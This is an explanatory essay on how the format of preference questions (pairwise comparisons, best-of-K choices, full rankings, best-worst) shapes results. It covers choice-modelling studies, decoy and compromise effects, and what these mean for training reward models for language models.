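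With normal noise, A's lead over C shrinks among people who rank B first, because A's random draw was probably lower than usual for them. A beats C 89% of the time in a direct comparison, but only 82% of the time among people who put B first. With Gumbel noise, knowing that someone ranked B first doesn't change the probability that they rank A above C.

Yan and Yoo ran the standard test of equal utilities on 10,000 simulated samples of each size. At the 5% level, it rejected equality in 20% of samples of 100 people and 78% of samples of 500. With Gumbel noise, it rejected equality about 5% of the time, as it should.

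The same problem appeared in a more realistic simulation, which used people's tastes from a real survey about electricity suppliers to generate 1,195 rankings of four suppliers. With normal noise, the estimated scale fell from 1 at the first stage to 0.75 at the second and 0.59 at the third, although the true scale never changed. The test rejected equal utilities across all three stages in 99% of samples.

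Differences between people can distort the test's result more seriously. In the earlier example, half the people give A, B and C strengths of 16, 4 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 4 and 16. If everyone ranks by the Plackett-Luce model and keeps the same strengths throughout, C takes about twice as many first places as B. But 16 in 17 of the people who put A first belong to the half that likes C least, so people who put A first put B second more than three times as often as C. No multiplier can reconcile these second choices, which favour B over C, with the first choices, which favour C over B. Even a test that allows for scale will therefore give the result "preferences differ".

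A failed stage-by-stage test therefore shows that the exploded logit is wrong for the data, but not whether people rank lower places differently. They may, but when Liang and colleagues had people rank ten values twice, last place was nearly as stable as first, so people's certainty did not fall steadily from the top of the list to the bottom.

For three options, a researcher can check second places without modeling the noise by using the earlier formula, which subtracts a top-choice probability from a pairwise one. In Yan and Yoo's example, the formula correctly gives the order A, B, C a probability of 0.730 − 0.247 = 0.483, even though the exploded logit fails.

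Another remedy is to use a more flexible model. *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis* (Nair, Bhat and Pendyala) applies models with normal noise to rankings. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) proposes a method that doesn't require specifying the shape of the noise. With full rankings, the method also allows people's tastes to vary and the noise in different options to be correlated. Its error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many people, compared with four times for most methods.

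### Best, second-best and worst obesity policies

In *Two for the price of one*, Huls, Lancsar and colleagues (2022) made the largest direct comparison of first and second choices. They asked Australian taxpayers about policies to reduce obesity, such as a tax on sugary drinks or a ban on advertising unhealthy food to children. Each policy had an effect on the obesity rate and a yearly cost in extra tax. Each choice set contained two policies and the option of no new policy.

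Huls and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three formats:

- best-worst: choose the best of the three options, then the worst of the remaining two
- best-best: choose the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two
- ranking: number the options 1, 2 and 3

Everyone answered 16 sets, and all three formats drew on the same sets. Each answer implies a complete order of three options, so Huls and colleagues could analyse all the data with the same exploded logit model, with weights that could vary between people.

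The table shows how much people would pay per year for a fall of one percentage point in the obesity rate, and how consistent their choices are. Consistency is measured by the size of utility differences relative to noise, and is set to 1 for first choices in the best-worst format.

| Format | People | Value, first choice | Value, second choice | Consistency, first choice | Consistency, second choice |
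|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst | 997 | $5.77 | $7.71 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Best-best | 926 | $5.72 | $6.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Ranking | 1,012 | $5.44 | $6.40 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

In every format, people's second choices implied a higher value for reducing obesity than their first choices did. When Huls and colleagues combined the formats, the values were $5.61 for first choices and $7.59 for second choices. They then tested whether each format's first and second choices could share one set of preferences, allowing for differences in scale and for changes in scale over the 16 sets. The test statistics were 860 for best-worst, 508 for best-best and 187 for ranking. By our calculation, values above about 49 are significant at the 5% level, so the test rejected shared preferences in all three formats, least strongly for ranking.

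Yan and Yoo's objection applies to these three tests. The model allows only for the kind of differences between people that it assumes. A fit to second choices alone is especially vulnerable to the objection, because people's first choices determine which two options they compare next. Some of the gap between $5.61 and $7.59 may therefore come from the model.

The objection is much weaker for comparisons between formats. If people in all three groups had answered from the same distribution of rankings, even a wrong model would have given the same utilities for each group, apart from chance. But the formats failed this test too. The statistic was 132 for first choices and 224 for second choices, against a threshold of about 88. (These thresholds are only approximate when the model is wrong.)

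The result for first choices also bears on whether people choose the same option they would rank first. The earlier studies found little difference in sets of three or four, but Huls and colleagues found a significant difference in sets of three. They had nearly 47,000 first choices, enough to detect small differences, and the value of reducing obesity ranged only from $5.44 to $5.77. The model also estimates how much tastes vary between people, so the formats could differ in that variation and not in the average. No group in the study chose only a best option, so all the first choices came from people who had to give further answers.

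Comparing best-best with best-worst is useful because their second questions are logically the same. Once a person has chosen the best of three options, calling one of the remaining two worse is the same as calling the other better. Yet when Huls and colleagues fitted one set of preferences to all the second choices, people were about 40% more consistent when picking the better option than when picking the worse one.

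When Huls and colleagues fitted one set of preferences to the first choices from all three formats, the consistency of those choices did not differ significantly between formats. First choices in the best-worst format look the most consistent in the table, but this advantage may not be real, since people in the best-best format answered the same first question.

### Which format do Huls and colleagues recommend?

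Huls and colleagues recommend that researchers generally ask only for the best option. They recommend best-best or ranking over best-worst if a researcher needs more information from each set, for example because few people have the disease she is studying.

People found ranking the easiest. In the ranking group, 69% called the task easy, compared with 59% for choosing the worst option and 49% for choosing the second best. People who ranked were also the least likely to want a different format. In their group, 27% would have preferred best-worst and 36% best-best, compared with 38% to 41% for each alternative in the other two groups.

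Best-best gave the most precise estimate of the value of reducing obesity when Huls and colleagues combined first and second choices. By our calculation, a best-worst survey would need about twice as many people to match that precision.

Huls and colleagues conclude that all three formats are more efficient than first choices alone, but this did not hold for every quantity. For the value of reducing obesity, adding second choices made the estimate more precise in the best-best format, slightly less precise in ranking and much less precise in best-worst. Extra answers can reduce precision if they are noisy or reflect different preferences.

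The recommendation comes from a survey with three options per set. Ranking eight options requires many more comparisons, so people might no longer find ranking the easiest format.

### Is choosing the worst the opposite of choosing the best?

People may pay most attention to advantages when they look for the best option, and to drawbacks when they look for something to reject. Huls and colleagues cite earlier psychological research on this shift. Suppose one job is average in every way, while another has an excellent salary and terrible hours. We score the average job at zero and give the other 3 points for salary and −3 for hours. If a person counts advantages double when choosing the better job, the second job scores 6 − 3 = 3 and she picks it. If she counts drawbacks double when choosing the worse job, it scores 3 − 6 = −3 and she picks it again.

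Krucien and colleagues tested for such differences by asking people with chronic pain about pain-management programmes. In each of 12 sets of three programmes, 156 people chose the best and another 155 chose the worst. Choices of the best programme implied that people would pay £16.10 for better information, while choices of the worst implied £8.60. The formats differed significantly on two of the four non-price features. Noise alone can't explain this, because money values don't depend on scale. However, the main analysis treated each person's 12 answers as independent, which may overstate the significance.

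The best choices were also about 20% more consistent than the worst choices. If people read both answers off one Plackett-Luce ranking, we would expect the worst choices to look more consistent, because last places imply a larger gap between the items. For example, if A, B and C have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, a researcher would estimate the difference in log strength between A and C at 0.92 from first places but 1.16 from last places. With normal noise, which is symmetric, we would expect no general difference. The extra noise in the worst choices is therefore probably real.

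Krucien and colleagues also found a problem with asking for both answers and analysing only the best choices. A third group of 517 people chose both the best and the worst programme, and their best choices were less consistent than those of people who chose only the best. The choices of 92% of this third group fitted a pattern of ignoring the price, compared with 64% in the group that chose only the best.

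This comparison is weaker than the one between best and worst choices. Krucien and colleagues recruited the third group four months earlier, and it differed from the best-only group in age, gender and income, although they adjusted for these differences. Their model also can't distinguish a person who ignores the price from one who cares very little about it. They urge caution in substituting best-worst questions for ordinary best choices.

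*Is Best–Worst Scaling Suitable for Health State Valuation?* (Krucien, Watson and Ryan, 2017) also found low agreement between best-worst scaling and ordinary choices in valuing health states. Some preferences reversed between the two methods.

In 2014, Guy Hawkins and colleagues compared the same three kinds of question as the chronic pain study and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Huls and colleagues, people's first choices were similar whether or not they also had to make a second choice. Options that people often chose as best were rarely chosen as worst, and Hawkins and colleagues concluded that best and worst choices draw on the same information. In 2019, Hawkins, Towhidul Islam and Anthony Marley defended this view in *Like it or not, you are using one value representation*, which tested how well models predicted new answers.

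An inverse relation between best and worst choices is fairly weak evidence that they express the same preferences, though, because they can still imply different trade-offs between features. People in the chronic pain study valued better information whether they chose the best or the worst programme, but the amount they would pay for it differed by a factor of nearly two.

Huls and colleagues review nine earlier studies that compared first choices with later or worst choices. They classify five as finding different preferences and four as not finding them. All four transport studies found a difference, but only one of the other five did. This could be a coincidence, or the usual models may fit transport choices less well.

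One of the transport studies, by Marek Giergiczny and colleagues in 2017, used both best-best and best-worst questions. In each format, first choices alone gave significantly different money values from all choices together, even after a correction for scale. But when they analysed both formats with the same exploded logit, the two formats gave similar preferences and scale. We would expect this if people answered from the same rankings in both formats and the exploded logit was wrong. The obesity study doesn't fit that explanation, because its formats also differed from each other.

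### Models whose strengths change down the list

Some machine-learning models of rankings don't assume that an option's strength stays the same from one place to the next. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) studies the ranked lists of schools that families submit when they apply. Its models give each of the first few places its own full set of weights, so distance from home might matter more for first choice than for third. They are meant to capture how one family's preferences vary as it builds its list, whereas earlier studies mostly looked at differences between groups of families.

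The contextual repeated selection model in *Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) still assumes that a person fills in her ranking from the top, but it lets each remaining option raise or lower the utility of the others. For example, once a voter has ranked one left-wing candidate first, the model can make another left-wing candidate more likely to come second, which the Plackett-Luce model can't do. Seshadri and colleagues report that their model fits real rankings significantly better than existing methods, on data that range from races to ranked-choice elections.

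Better fit is a good reason to use these models for prediction, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences change as they move down their list. In Yan and Yoo's simulations, models with separate utilities for each place often fitted significantly better even though nobody's preferences changed. The same would be true in the population with two opposite groups.

People can also use lower places for a different purpose from first place. A family that has listed two very popular schools may put a less popular one third as a safe fallback. The third choice then reflects the family's chances of admission as well as its preferences. A model with separate weights for third place could predict such choices well, but a researcher who treated those weights as preferences would misunderstand what families want.

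## Why do answers change with the format?

Answers can change with the format for at least four reasons. A larger set includes other options, which can change how people see the two they would compare in a pairwise question. A larger set also takes more effort to judge. A full ranking makes people place some options above others even if they like them equally. And a different question can lead people to weigh the same options differently.

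A researcher can tell these causes apart because each should affect different answers.

| Cause | Where answers should differ | What should remove the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other options on show | Between pairs and larger sets, but not between choosing and ranking from the same set | Keeping the same options in view for every question |
| Effort | Mostly in rankings of large sets, largely as extra noise | Fewer options, or more time and better pay |
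| Forced distinctions | In the middle of rankings, and wherever options are nearly tied | Letting people report ties |
| The question itself | Even between two questions about the same small set | Asking the same question |

### How a third option can raise another's share

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between options in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each option had two features. In the beer question, one six-pack was 80 cents cheaper and the other was 20 points better in quality, so neither was better on both.

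The researchers then added a decoy, which was worse than one of the two options (the target) but not clearly worse than the other (the competitor). If the target is the cheaper beer, the decoy could cost the same as the target but score 10 points lower for quality. Hardly anyone chooses such a decoy, but adding it can make more people choose the target. This is called the attraction effect.

When students chose between two cars, 44% picked Car A. When the set also included a decoy that was worse than Car A, 66% picked it. This breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises another option's share.

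The two figures come from different small groups of students, so the gap between them could be partly due to chance. But if both figures hold for the population, no single ranking distribution can produce them. Car B wins the pairwise comparison, while Car A wins the best-of-three choice. If people's rankings of the three cars match their best-of-three choices, splitting those rankings into pairs will also show a majority preferring Car A to Car B, which contradicts the direct pairwise labels.

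*Notes on (Huber et al. 1982)*, a summary of the experiment, puts the average effect lower, at 9.2 percentage points. The effect was smaller still when the same people answered twice. Two weeks after the main task, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, and the target's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. People switched between the target and the competitor 109 times, and in 63% of these switches they chose the target when the decoy was present. Most of the switching was therefore ordinary inconsistency. Huber and colleagues suspect, however, that some students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

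Huber and colleagues offer several possible explanations. A decoy of very low quality widens the range of quality among the options, so the competitor's 20-point advantage may look smaller. People may also assume that every option on sale is popular and take the decoy as a sign that others like that kind of product.

Another possibility is that people choose from three options by comparing them in pairs and counting wins. Suppose someone is evenly split between the cheap beer and the good beer. The cheap beer is certain to beat the decoy, but the good beer might lose to the decoy on price, so the cheap beer wins more comparisons on average. Best-of-K choices can therefore differ from pairwise labels even if people make them by comparing pairs.

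### Why people choose the middle option

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify. A decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, because the target is plainly better than the decoy. This idea also led him to predict the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when it is in the middle of the set. If someone can't decide whether price or quality matters more, a mid-priced product of medium quality is easy to justify.

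A new option can also take customers from the middle one, because the two are similar. Simonson therefore could not predict whether the middle option's total share would rise or fall, but he expected it to gain share relative to the other original option. In his experiments, brands tended to gain share when they became the compromise option.

An option can gain on a rival without breaking regularity. Suppose diners split evenly between mild and medium curry. After the canteen adds a hot one, 45% choose medium, 30% choose mild and 25% choose hot. Medium now leads mild by three to two, but its share has fallen, so regularity holds. A ranking distribution can produce both sets of shares if 20% of diners rank the curries hot, mild, medium and 5% rank them hot, medium, mild.

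That would be an unusual set of tastes, since a fifth of diners would prefer both mild and hot to medium. If all diners liked a curry less the further it was from their favourite strength, adding hot would take diners only from medium, and mild would keep its 50%. A compromise effect can therefore be evidence against a plausible kind of fixed preference even when some distribution of rankings could still explain it.

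Simonson also found that both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. People who chose the target or the compromise tended to have made more elaborate and difficult decisions, which makes it less likely that people choose these options simply to save effort.

### Does the attraction effect replicate?

The size of the attraction effect varies widely. In *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) studied it for beer, cars and television sets. They found that seven variables explained much of the variation, including people's knowledge of the product, their involvement in the task, the decoy's similarity to the target, and the decoy's perceived popularity.

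Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that the attraction effect depends on describing options with numbers. It can occur when people choose between toaster ovens with numerical ratings, such as 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. It typically disappears when people taste a drink or see the quality of a hotel room in a photo. They suggest that people can't easily make the comparisons behind the effect when they see or taste a feature, and they question the effect's practical importance.

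*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, covering 23 kinds of product. Only 11 gave a reliable effect. If "reliable" means significant at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about five, so the results are some evidence that the effect exists. But they suggest that a researcher who adds a decoy to an ordinary set of products will usually not detect it.

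Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that these failures are unsurprising, because a decoy has little influence when people care strongly about a feature or don't notice that the target is better than the decoy. He maintains that well-designed studies often find the effect, particularly when price is one of the features. Earlier experiments also found it for lotteries that people played for real money, so it is not limited to imaginary purchases.

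A later paper, *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*, describes the attraction effect as relatively robust but dependent on the options and the task. Showing the options as pictures usually weakens it. Sometimes the decoy helps the competitor instead, which is called the repulsion effect. If this raises the competitor's share above its share when only the original two options are offered, it also breaks regularity. An average effect near zero could therefore hide real effects in opposite directions.

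The evidence supports an attraction effect when people compare a few numerical features and can easily see that one option is worse than another. The effect is a serious concern for surveys that describe products in tables of features. It is less clear that it matters when people judge whole experiences, such as the taste of a meal.

### Does ranking a larger set take too much effort?

Suppose someone compares options two at a time. Finding the best of four takes three comparisons, while ranking all four takes up to five, even with the most efficient method. For eight options, finding the best takes seven comparisons and ranking them all takes up to 16. The extra work of ranking therefore grows quickly with the size of the set. This fits the lunch experiment, where choices and rankings gave similar utilities for sets of four but not for sets of eight.

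If people respond to a larger task by making more mistakes, it will mostly add noise. But they may also skip some options, which can change the results in other ways. Suppose everyone agrees on the order of eight dishes, but each person looks at only four, picked at random, and chooses the best of those. The best dish gets only 50% of the choices, because half the people never look at it. The second-best dish gets 29%, although nobody would choose it over the best in a pair, so skipping options can break regularity even without a decoy.

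Someone who finds the task too hard might also give up and pick "none of these", which would raise that option's share in larger sets. Psychologists call this choice overload, and the evidence for it is mixed. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the average effect across experiments was about zero, and Alexander Chernev and colleagues in 2015 that it depends on the context.

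People in the cork oak and obesity surveys didn't find ranking especially hard, but they ranked only three options at a time. We expect effort to matter most in larger sets.

*Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on attention and fatigue. Its 141 participants each made 196 choices from sets of two to five lotteries. In the group they timed, the median session took just over 13 minutes, or about four seconds per choice.

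People seemed to pay attention despite this speed. Some sets included a lottery with both the largest prize and the best chance of winning, or one with the smallest prize and the worst chance. Of the 141 participants, 100 always chose the best lottery when it was available and never chose the worst, and another 25 made only one mistake. McCausland and colleagues also tested whether people kept choosing one lottery from a pair and then switched permanently to the other, which could be due to learning or tiredness. The test was significant for 12 people, compared with about seven expected by chance, so most people showed no sign of changing their behaviour during the session. However, participants did not have to rank the lotteries.

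Larger sets of options can also make answers more reliable. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, Bower and Balzano (2020) suggest that when people see only two options, they may judge them only on the few features that stand out. They cite a 2017 study by Kaufman and colleagues, who asked people how compact the shapes of electoral districts were and got more reliable data from larger sets.

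In that study, everyone judged district A more compact than B, 67% judged B more compact than C, and only 70% judged A more compact than C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should beat C even more often than it beats B. Bower and Balzano argue that people use different features for different pairs, because A's shape differs from the others in an obvious way while B and C look alike.

But a population with fixed rankings could give exactly the same answers. Suppose 67% rank the districts A, B, C, 3% rank them A, C, B, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B every time, B beats C 67% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, warns of the same difficulty in studies that try to measure how hard options are to compare. If researchers pool people with different tastes and treat them as one typical person, the data can violate standard models even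 when every comparison is equally hard.

### What happens when people have to break ties?

A diner who likes pasta and salad equally has to put one above the other in an ordinary ranking. A pairwise question without a "no preference" answer also forces her to choose, but only between those two dishes. In a best-of-K choice, she has to break a tie only if the tie is between her favourites.

If forced distinctions explain why the formats differ, the middle places in a ranking should be unstable. Liang and colleagues found this instability when people ranked ten life values twice. In their best-worst task, an average of 2.28 of the ten values were never chosen as best or worst, so many people may have had little preference among the values in the middle.

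When people must rank options they like equally, their arbitrary answers do not always cancel out. Suppose 36% of people prefer A, 24% prefer B, and 40% like them equally. If the indifferent people choose at random, A will rank above B 56% of the time. If they keep the order shown, A will rank higher 76% of the time when it is listed first, but only 36% of the time when B is. Forcing people to choose can therefore change which option wins unless the researcher shuffles the list for each person.

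Breaking ties by position can also make a format look more reliable than it is. Liang and colleagues showed the ten values in random order in the ranking task, but kept the order within each best-worst set fixed. A person who breaks ties by picking the value nearer the top would give the same answers in both best-worst tasks, but her rankings could change. This may explain part of the best-worst task's greater consistency. A better way to test the effect of forced distinctions would be to allow some people to give ties in the ranking task and compare their answers with those of people who could not.

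### Do people already have preferences, or form them when asked?

Some researchers think people have stable preferences, which each format reveals with some error. Others think people construct at least some preferences while answering, so the question and the options shown help determine the result. Liang and colleagues point out that the format matters on both views.

The idea of constructed preferences owes much to the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who in 1971 reported preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. If people had a settled value for each gamble and used it to answer both questions, we wouldn't expect their answers to conflict so systematically.

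People may have stable preferences but report them with some error. This can explain why rankings of handwriting matched pairwise comparisons so closely, and why rankings of life values agreed with best-worst answers about as well as noise would allow. It can also explain some cases where pairwise labels and top choices give different winners.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with stable preferences, such as the lotteries where the majority preference reversed between choosing and ranking, and the chronic pain study, where best and worst choices implied different values for better information. These results make more sense if people weighted the features differently depending on the question.

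However, the idea that people construct their preferences as they answer can explain almost any difference after the fact. It becomes testable when it predicts which way answers will change, as Simonson's theory of reasons did for compromises. His theory also suggests that formats should matter most when people aren't sure what they prefer, because they don't need to look for reasons otherwise. Simonson reports that the attraction effect became weaker but did not disappear when researchers explained product features in more detail.

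Liang and colleagues found another kind of change, caused by the wording of the labels rather than the format. People rated benevolence as more important when its label was "helpful, honest, forgiving", but rated security as less important when its label was "clean, national security, social order". For all ten values, ratings moved in the same direction in rankings and best-worst answers. The wording therefore influenced what people thought they were judging, and did so in much the same way in both formats.

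People may have stable preferences about familiar questions but form them while answering when a trade-off is unfamiliar. This would explain why the formats gave more similar results for handwriting than for lotteries. But those studies also differed in the number of options, the incentives and the analysis, so the comparison doesn't show that familiarity is the cause.

### Can one ranking distribution fit sets of every size?

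On a strict version of the stable view, one ranking distribution accounts for a person's choices from every set. The lottery experiment by McCausland and colleagues tested this directly. It used five lotteries, in which a higher chance of winning always came with a smaller prize. Each of the 141 participants chose six times from each of the 26 possible sets of two or more lotteries. They also made 40 choices from separate lotteries, which were included to make it harder to remember their earlier answers. Each participant received $10 and played one of the lotteries they had chosen.

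For each person, the researchers compared a model that allowed only the choice probabilities that a distribution over rankings can produce with one that allowed any choice probabilities. They used all the inequalities that Falmagne proved are sufficient for such a distribution to exist, so they didn't need to assume Luce's axiom or a particular kind of noise. The result is a Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the person's choices are under one model than under the other.

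Four people's choices were strong evidence against a ranking distribution, with Bayes factors of more than 50 to 1. For 115 people, the Bayes factor favoured a ranking distribution, but usually by less than 3 to 1. Even if a person's choices had fitted a ranking distribution perfectly, the Bayes factor could have favoured it by only about 17 to 1, because the unrestricted model also allows probabilities that satisfy the inequalities a ranking distribution implies.

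The combined evidence was much stronger. McCausland and colleagues estimate that a ranking distribution plausibly describes between 80% and 96% of people, even though they based the lotteries on ones that Amos Tversky had designed to produce circular choices. But none of the five lotteries was better than another on both prize and probability, so the experiment didn't include the kind of decoy that produces the attraction effect.

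McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024) later tested a wider range of options in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*. They asked 1,042 Canadians about 32 topics, including pizzas, paintings, phone plans and travel. Each topic had five options, and they again used all 26 sets. Each person saw only one set per topic, so earlier answers about the same options could not influence their choice. About 40 people saw each set.

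For most topics, the evidence either slightly favoured a single ranking distribution for the population or was close to neutral, and the results taken together were quite favourable to it. Some topics were designed to produce attraction or compromise effects, but the paper leaves a separate analysis of those effects for future work. With 40 people per set, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a nine-point attraction effect could easily go unnoticed in any one comparison.

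Stronger assumptions fit the data less well. Under Luce's axiom, if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C by at least the larger of those two majorities. The evidence on this varied by topic and was very strongly against it when people chose between ways of dividing a donation between charities. Another condition must hold if everyone has the same utilities and the noise in each option is independent. McCausland and colleagues found strong evidence against it when people judged how far north cities were and when they chose between flights or future payments. A population can violate both conditions even if each person satisfies them, so these failures may reflect differences between people.

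The two experiments suggest that people's choices from pairs and larger sets often fit one ranking distribution, even where the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models fail. But participants didn't rank the options in either experiment. People whose choices from all 26 sets fit a ranking distribution could still answer differently when asked to rank the five options.

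## Do reward models come out differently when trained on different formats?

Reward models trained on different formats can differ even when labellers never contradict themselves, because each format records a different part of the same preferences. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The most closely controlled comparison of training methods found no reliable difference, but it could have missed a large one.

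Reward models trained on different formats can differ because of the training method or because of the question that labellers answered. To test the training method, a developer can train two reward models on the same rankings, fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the whole rankings for one and splitting them into pairs for the other. Any difference between the models then comes from the method, because the labellers answered only once. To test the question, the developer can ask labellers about the same responses in two formats and compare their answers. Studies often change the method and the question together, which makes their results hard to interpret.

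### Best-of-four choices

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained reward models on best-of-K choices. Labellers saw four continuations of a text, or four summaries of an article, and picked the best. This way, a labeller had to read the prompt only once to judge several responses. The researchers had also tried asking for absolute scores, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently.

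Training fitted the reward model's scores to these choices with Luce's formula. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach a language model to write more positively or more descriptively, while the summarisation models used 60,000.

Best-of-K choices can favour unusual responses because similar ones split the vote, as in the red bus and blue bus problem. Ziegler and colleagues mention that similar outputs play a large role in their training, because all the responses come from the same model. Suppose three of four responses are nearly identical, and labellers are evenly split between that answer and the fourth. In pairs, the fourth response wins half the time against each of the others. In a best-of-four choice, it gets 50% of the votes and the others get about 17% each. A reward model trained on those choices will score the fourth response higher by log 3 = 1.10, while one trained on pairs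 will score all four equally.

Near-duplicates can also affect evaluations. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes compared two language models by showing labellers two responses from each and asking them to pick the best of the four. Suppose one model always gives the same answer to a prompt, the other gives two different ones, and each distinct answer is equally likely to be the labeller's favourite. The repetitive model would win half of the pairwise comparisons but only a third of the four-way choices.

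### Rankings of four to nine responses

For OpenAI's InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) instead had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, mainly to collect comparisons faster. The training set had about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the rankings implied between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties.

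InstructGPT's labellers first rated each response from 1 to 7 on its own and answered questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked the responses. The instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, whereas people gave strict rankings in most of the experiments on lotteries and consumer goods. A labeller who had already given two responses a 6 and a 4 had little left to decide when ranking them, so the rankings may reflect separate ratings as much as direct comparison.

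Labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compare this with 73% among researchers in an earlier summarisation project that collected pairwise labels. In the best-of-four summarisation project, researchers agreed on only about 60% of choices. The 73% and 60% figures are closer than they look, because random guessing would produce agreement on half of all pairs but only a quarter of four-way choices. Researchers' agreement was 46% of the way from chance to perfect for pairs and 47% for four-way choices. But the two projects used different outputs, so the match may be a coincidence.

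### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

Ouyang and colleagues first split the rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs into one data set. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning details of the training examples that did not help it judge new ones.

Repetition caused the overfitting. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the data, so a single pass can train the model on the same text eight times. The top response wins all eight of its pairs. Once the model has memorised that this text wins, it can predict the remaining pairs without having learned what makes a response good. Ouyang and colleagues note that their reward models tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

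Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together. The model scores each of the nine responses once, and all 36 comparisons contribute to a single adjustment. This also takes much less computation than processing the responses again for every pair. They report much better accuracy on new data but give no figures.

They also divided each prompt's total loss by its number of pairs. (Training tries to minimise the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the likelihood.) Without that step, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this grouping and averaging as the way to stop prompts with many responses from dominating.

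The shuffled and grouped versions used the same answers, so the overfitting is not evidence that people express different preferences when they rank. But it could mislead a developer who compares pairs split from rankings with separately collected pairwise labels. If she shuffles both data sets, the rankings may produce a worse reward model only because the same responses appear in several pairs.

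### What developers collect now

Reward models are usually trained on pairwise labels. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) says that standard training from human feedback typically collects only binary preferences. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) calls randomly chosen pairs with a Bradley-Terry model the de facto standard. It also says that nobody has contested this practice since 2017, which is an overstatement because Ziegler and colleagues used best-of-four choices in 2019. Neither paper surveys what companies do in private.

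*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a Plackett-Luce reward model to full rankings. The model scores a response by taking a weighted sum of its ratings on a rubric. For responses from two of three language model families, it agreed with several existing reward models about as well as they agreed with one another. For the third family, agreement was lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the reward models also differed in training data and design.

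### How a format can change the trained language model

A small difference in reward scores can lead to a large difference in what the language model writes. Suppose labellers are divided over short, medium and long answers in the same proportions as the canteen's diners were over mild, medium and hot curry. A reward model trained on their best-of-three choices scores short answers highest, 0.47 above medium ones and 0.13 above long ones. One trained on their pairwise labels scores medium answers highest, 0.61 above short ones and 0.41 above long ones.

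The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour. In Ziegler and colleagues' version, training maximises the following, where r is the response's score:

r − β × log(new probability of the response / original probability)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The best solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. If the three lengths were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the model trained on best-of-three choices will give short answers 79% of the time and medium ones less than 1% of the time. The model trained on pairs will give medium answers 98% of the time, even though each labeller answered from the same fixed order in both formats.

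A difference in scale alone can also matter, depending on how the developer adjusts the scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled rewards to have a variance of one, which removes any difference in scale between formats. Ouyang and colleagues only shifted the scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero. With that approach, a format that halves all the gaps between scores has the same effect as doubling β, so the language model stays closer to its original behaviour.

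### Two losses on the same kind of rankings

With plenty of data, the Plackett-Luce loss on whole rankings and the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs split from them lead to different scores only if the Plackett-Luce model is wrong.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compared the two losses with a simulated robot arm. The arm attempted a task, such as opening a drawer, while the program stored images of the scene. In each round of training, GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can interpret images, took four random groups of images and ranked the images within each group by how much progress they showed. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the arm to earn high rewards. They used groups of three, four and five images, and ran each version five times with different random seeds.

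The table shows how often the trained arm completed the task. The first figure in each cell is for the Plackett-Luce loss and the second for split pairs. In the last column, the AI model compared four separate pairs of images in each round instead of ranking groups.

| Task | Rankings of three | Rankings of four | Rankings of five | Separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74%, 83% | 86%, 84% | 81%, 89% | 89% |
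| Close a door | 40%, 44% | 48%, 52% | 54%, 47% | 39% |
| Press a button | 22%, 36% | 41%, 45% | 26%, 7% | 38% |

The Plackett-Luce loss did better in three of the nine comparisons and split pairs did better in six, with average success rates of 52% and 54% respectively. Only one difference was significant, 26% against 7% on the button-pressing task with rankings of five (p = 0.045), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the nine comparisons (p = 0.405).

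Katkuri and colleagues suggest that this result may show an advantage of keeping longer rankings whole. But on the drawer-opening task, splitting rankings of five into pairs worked better. Katkuri and colleagues also emphasise that in each task the Plackett-Luce method was competitive with the alternatives for at least one ranking size. That comparison favours Plackett-Luce, because it uses the best of three sizes, chosen after seeing the results.

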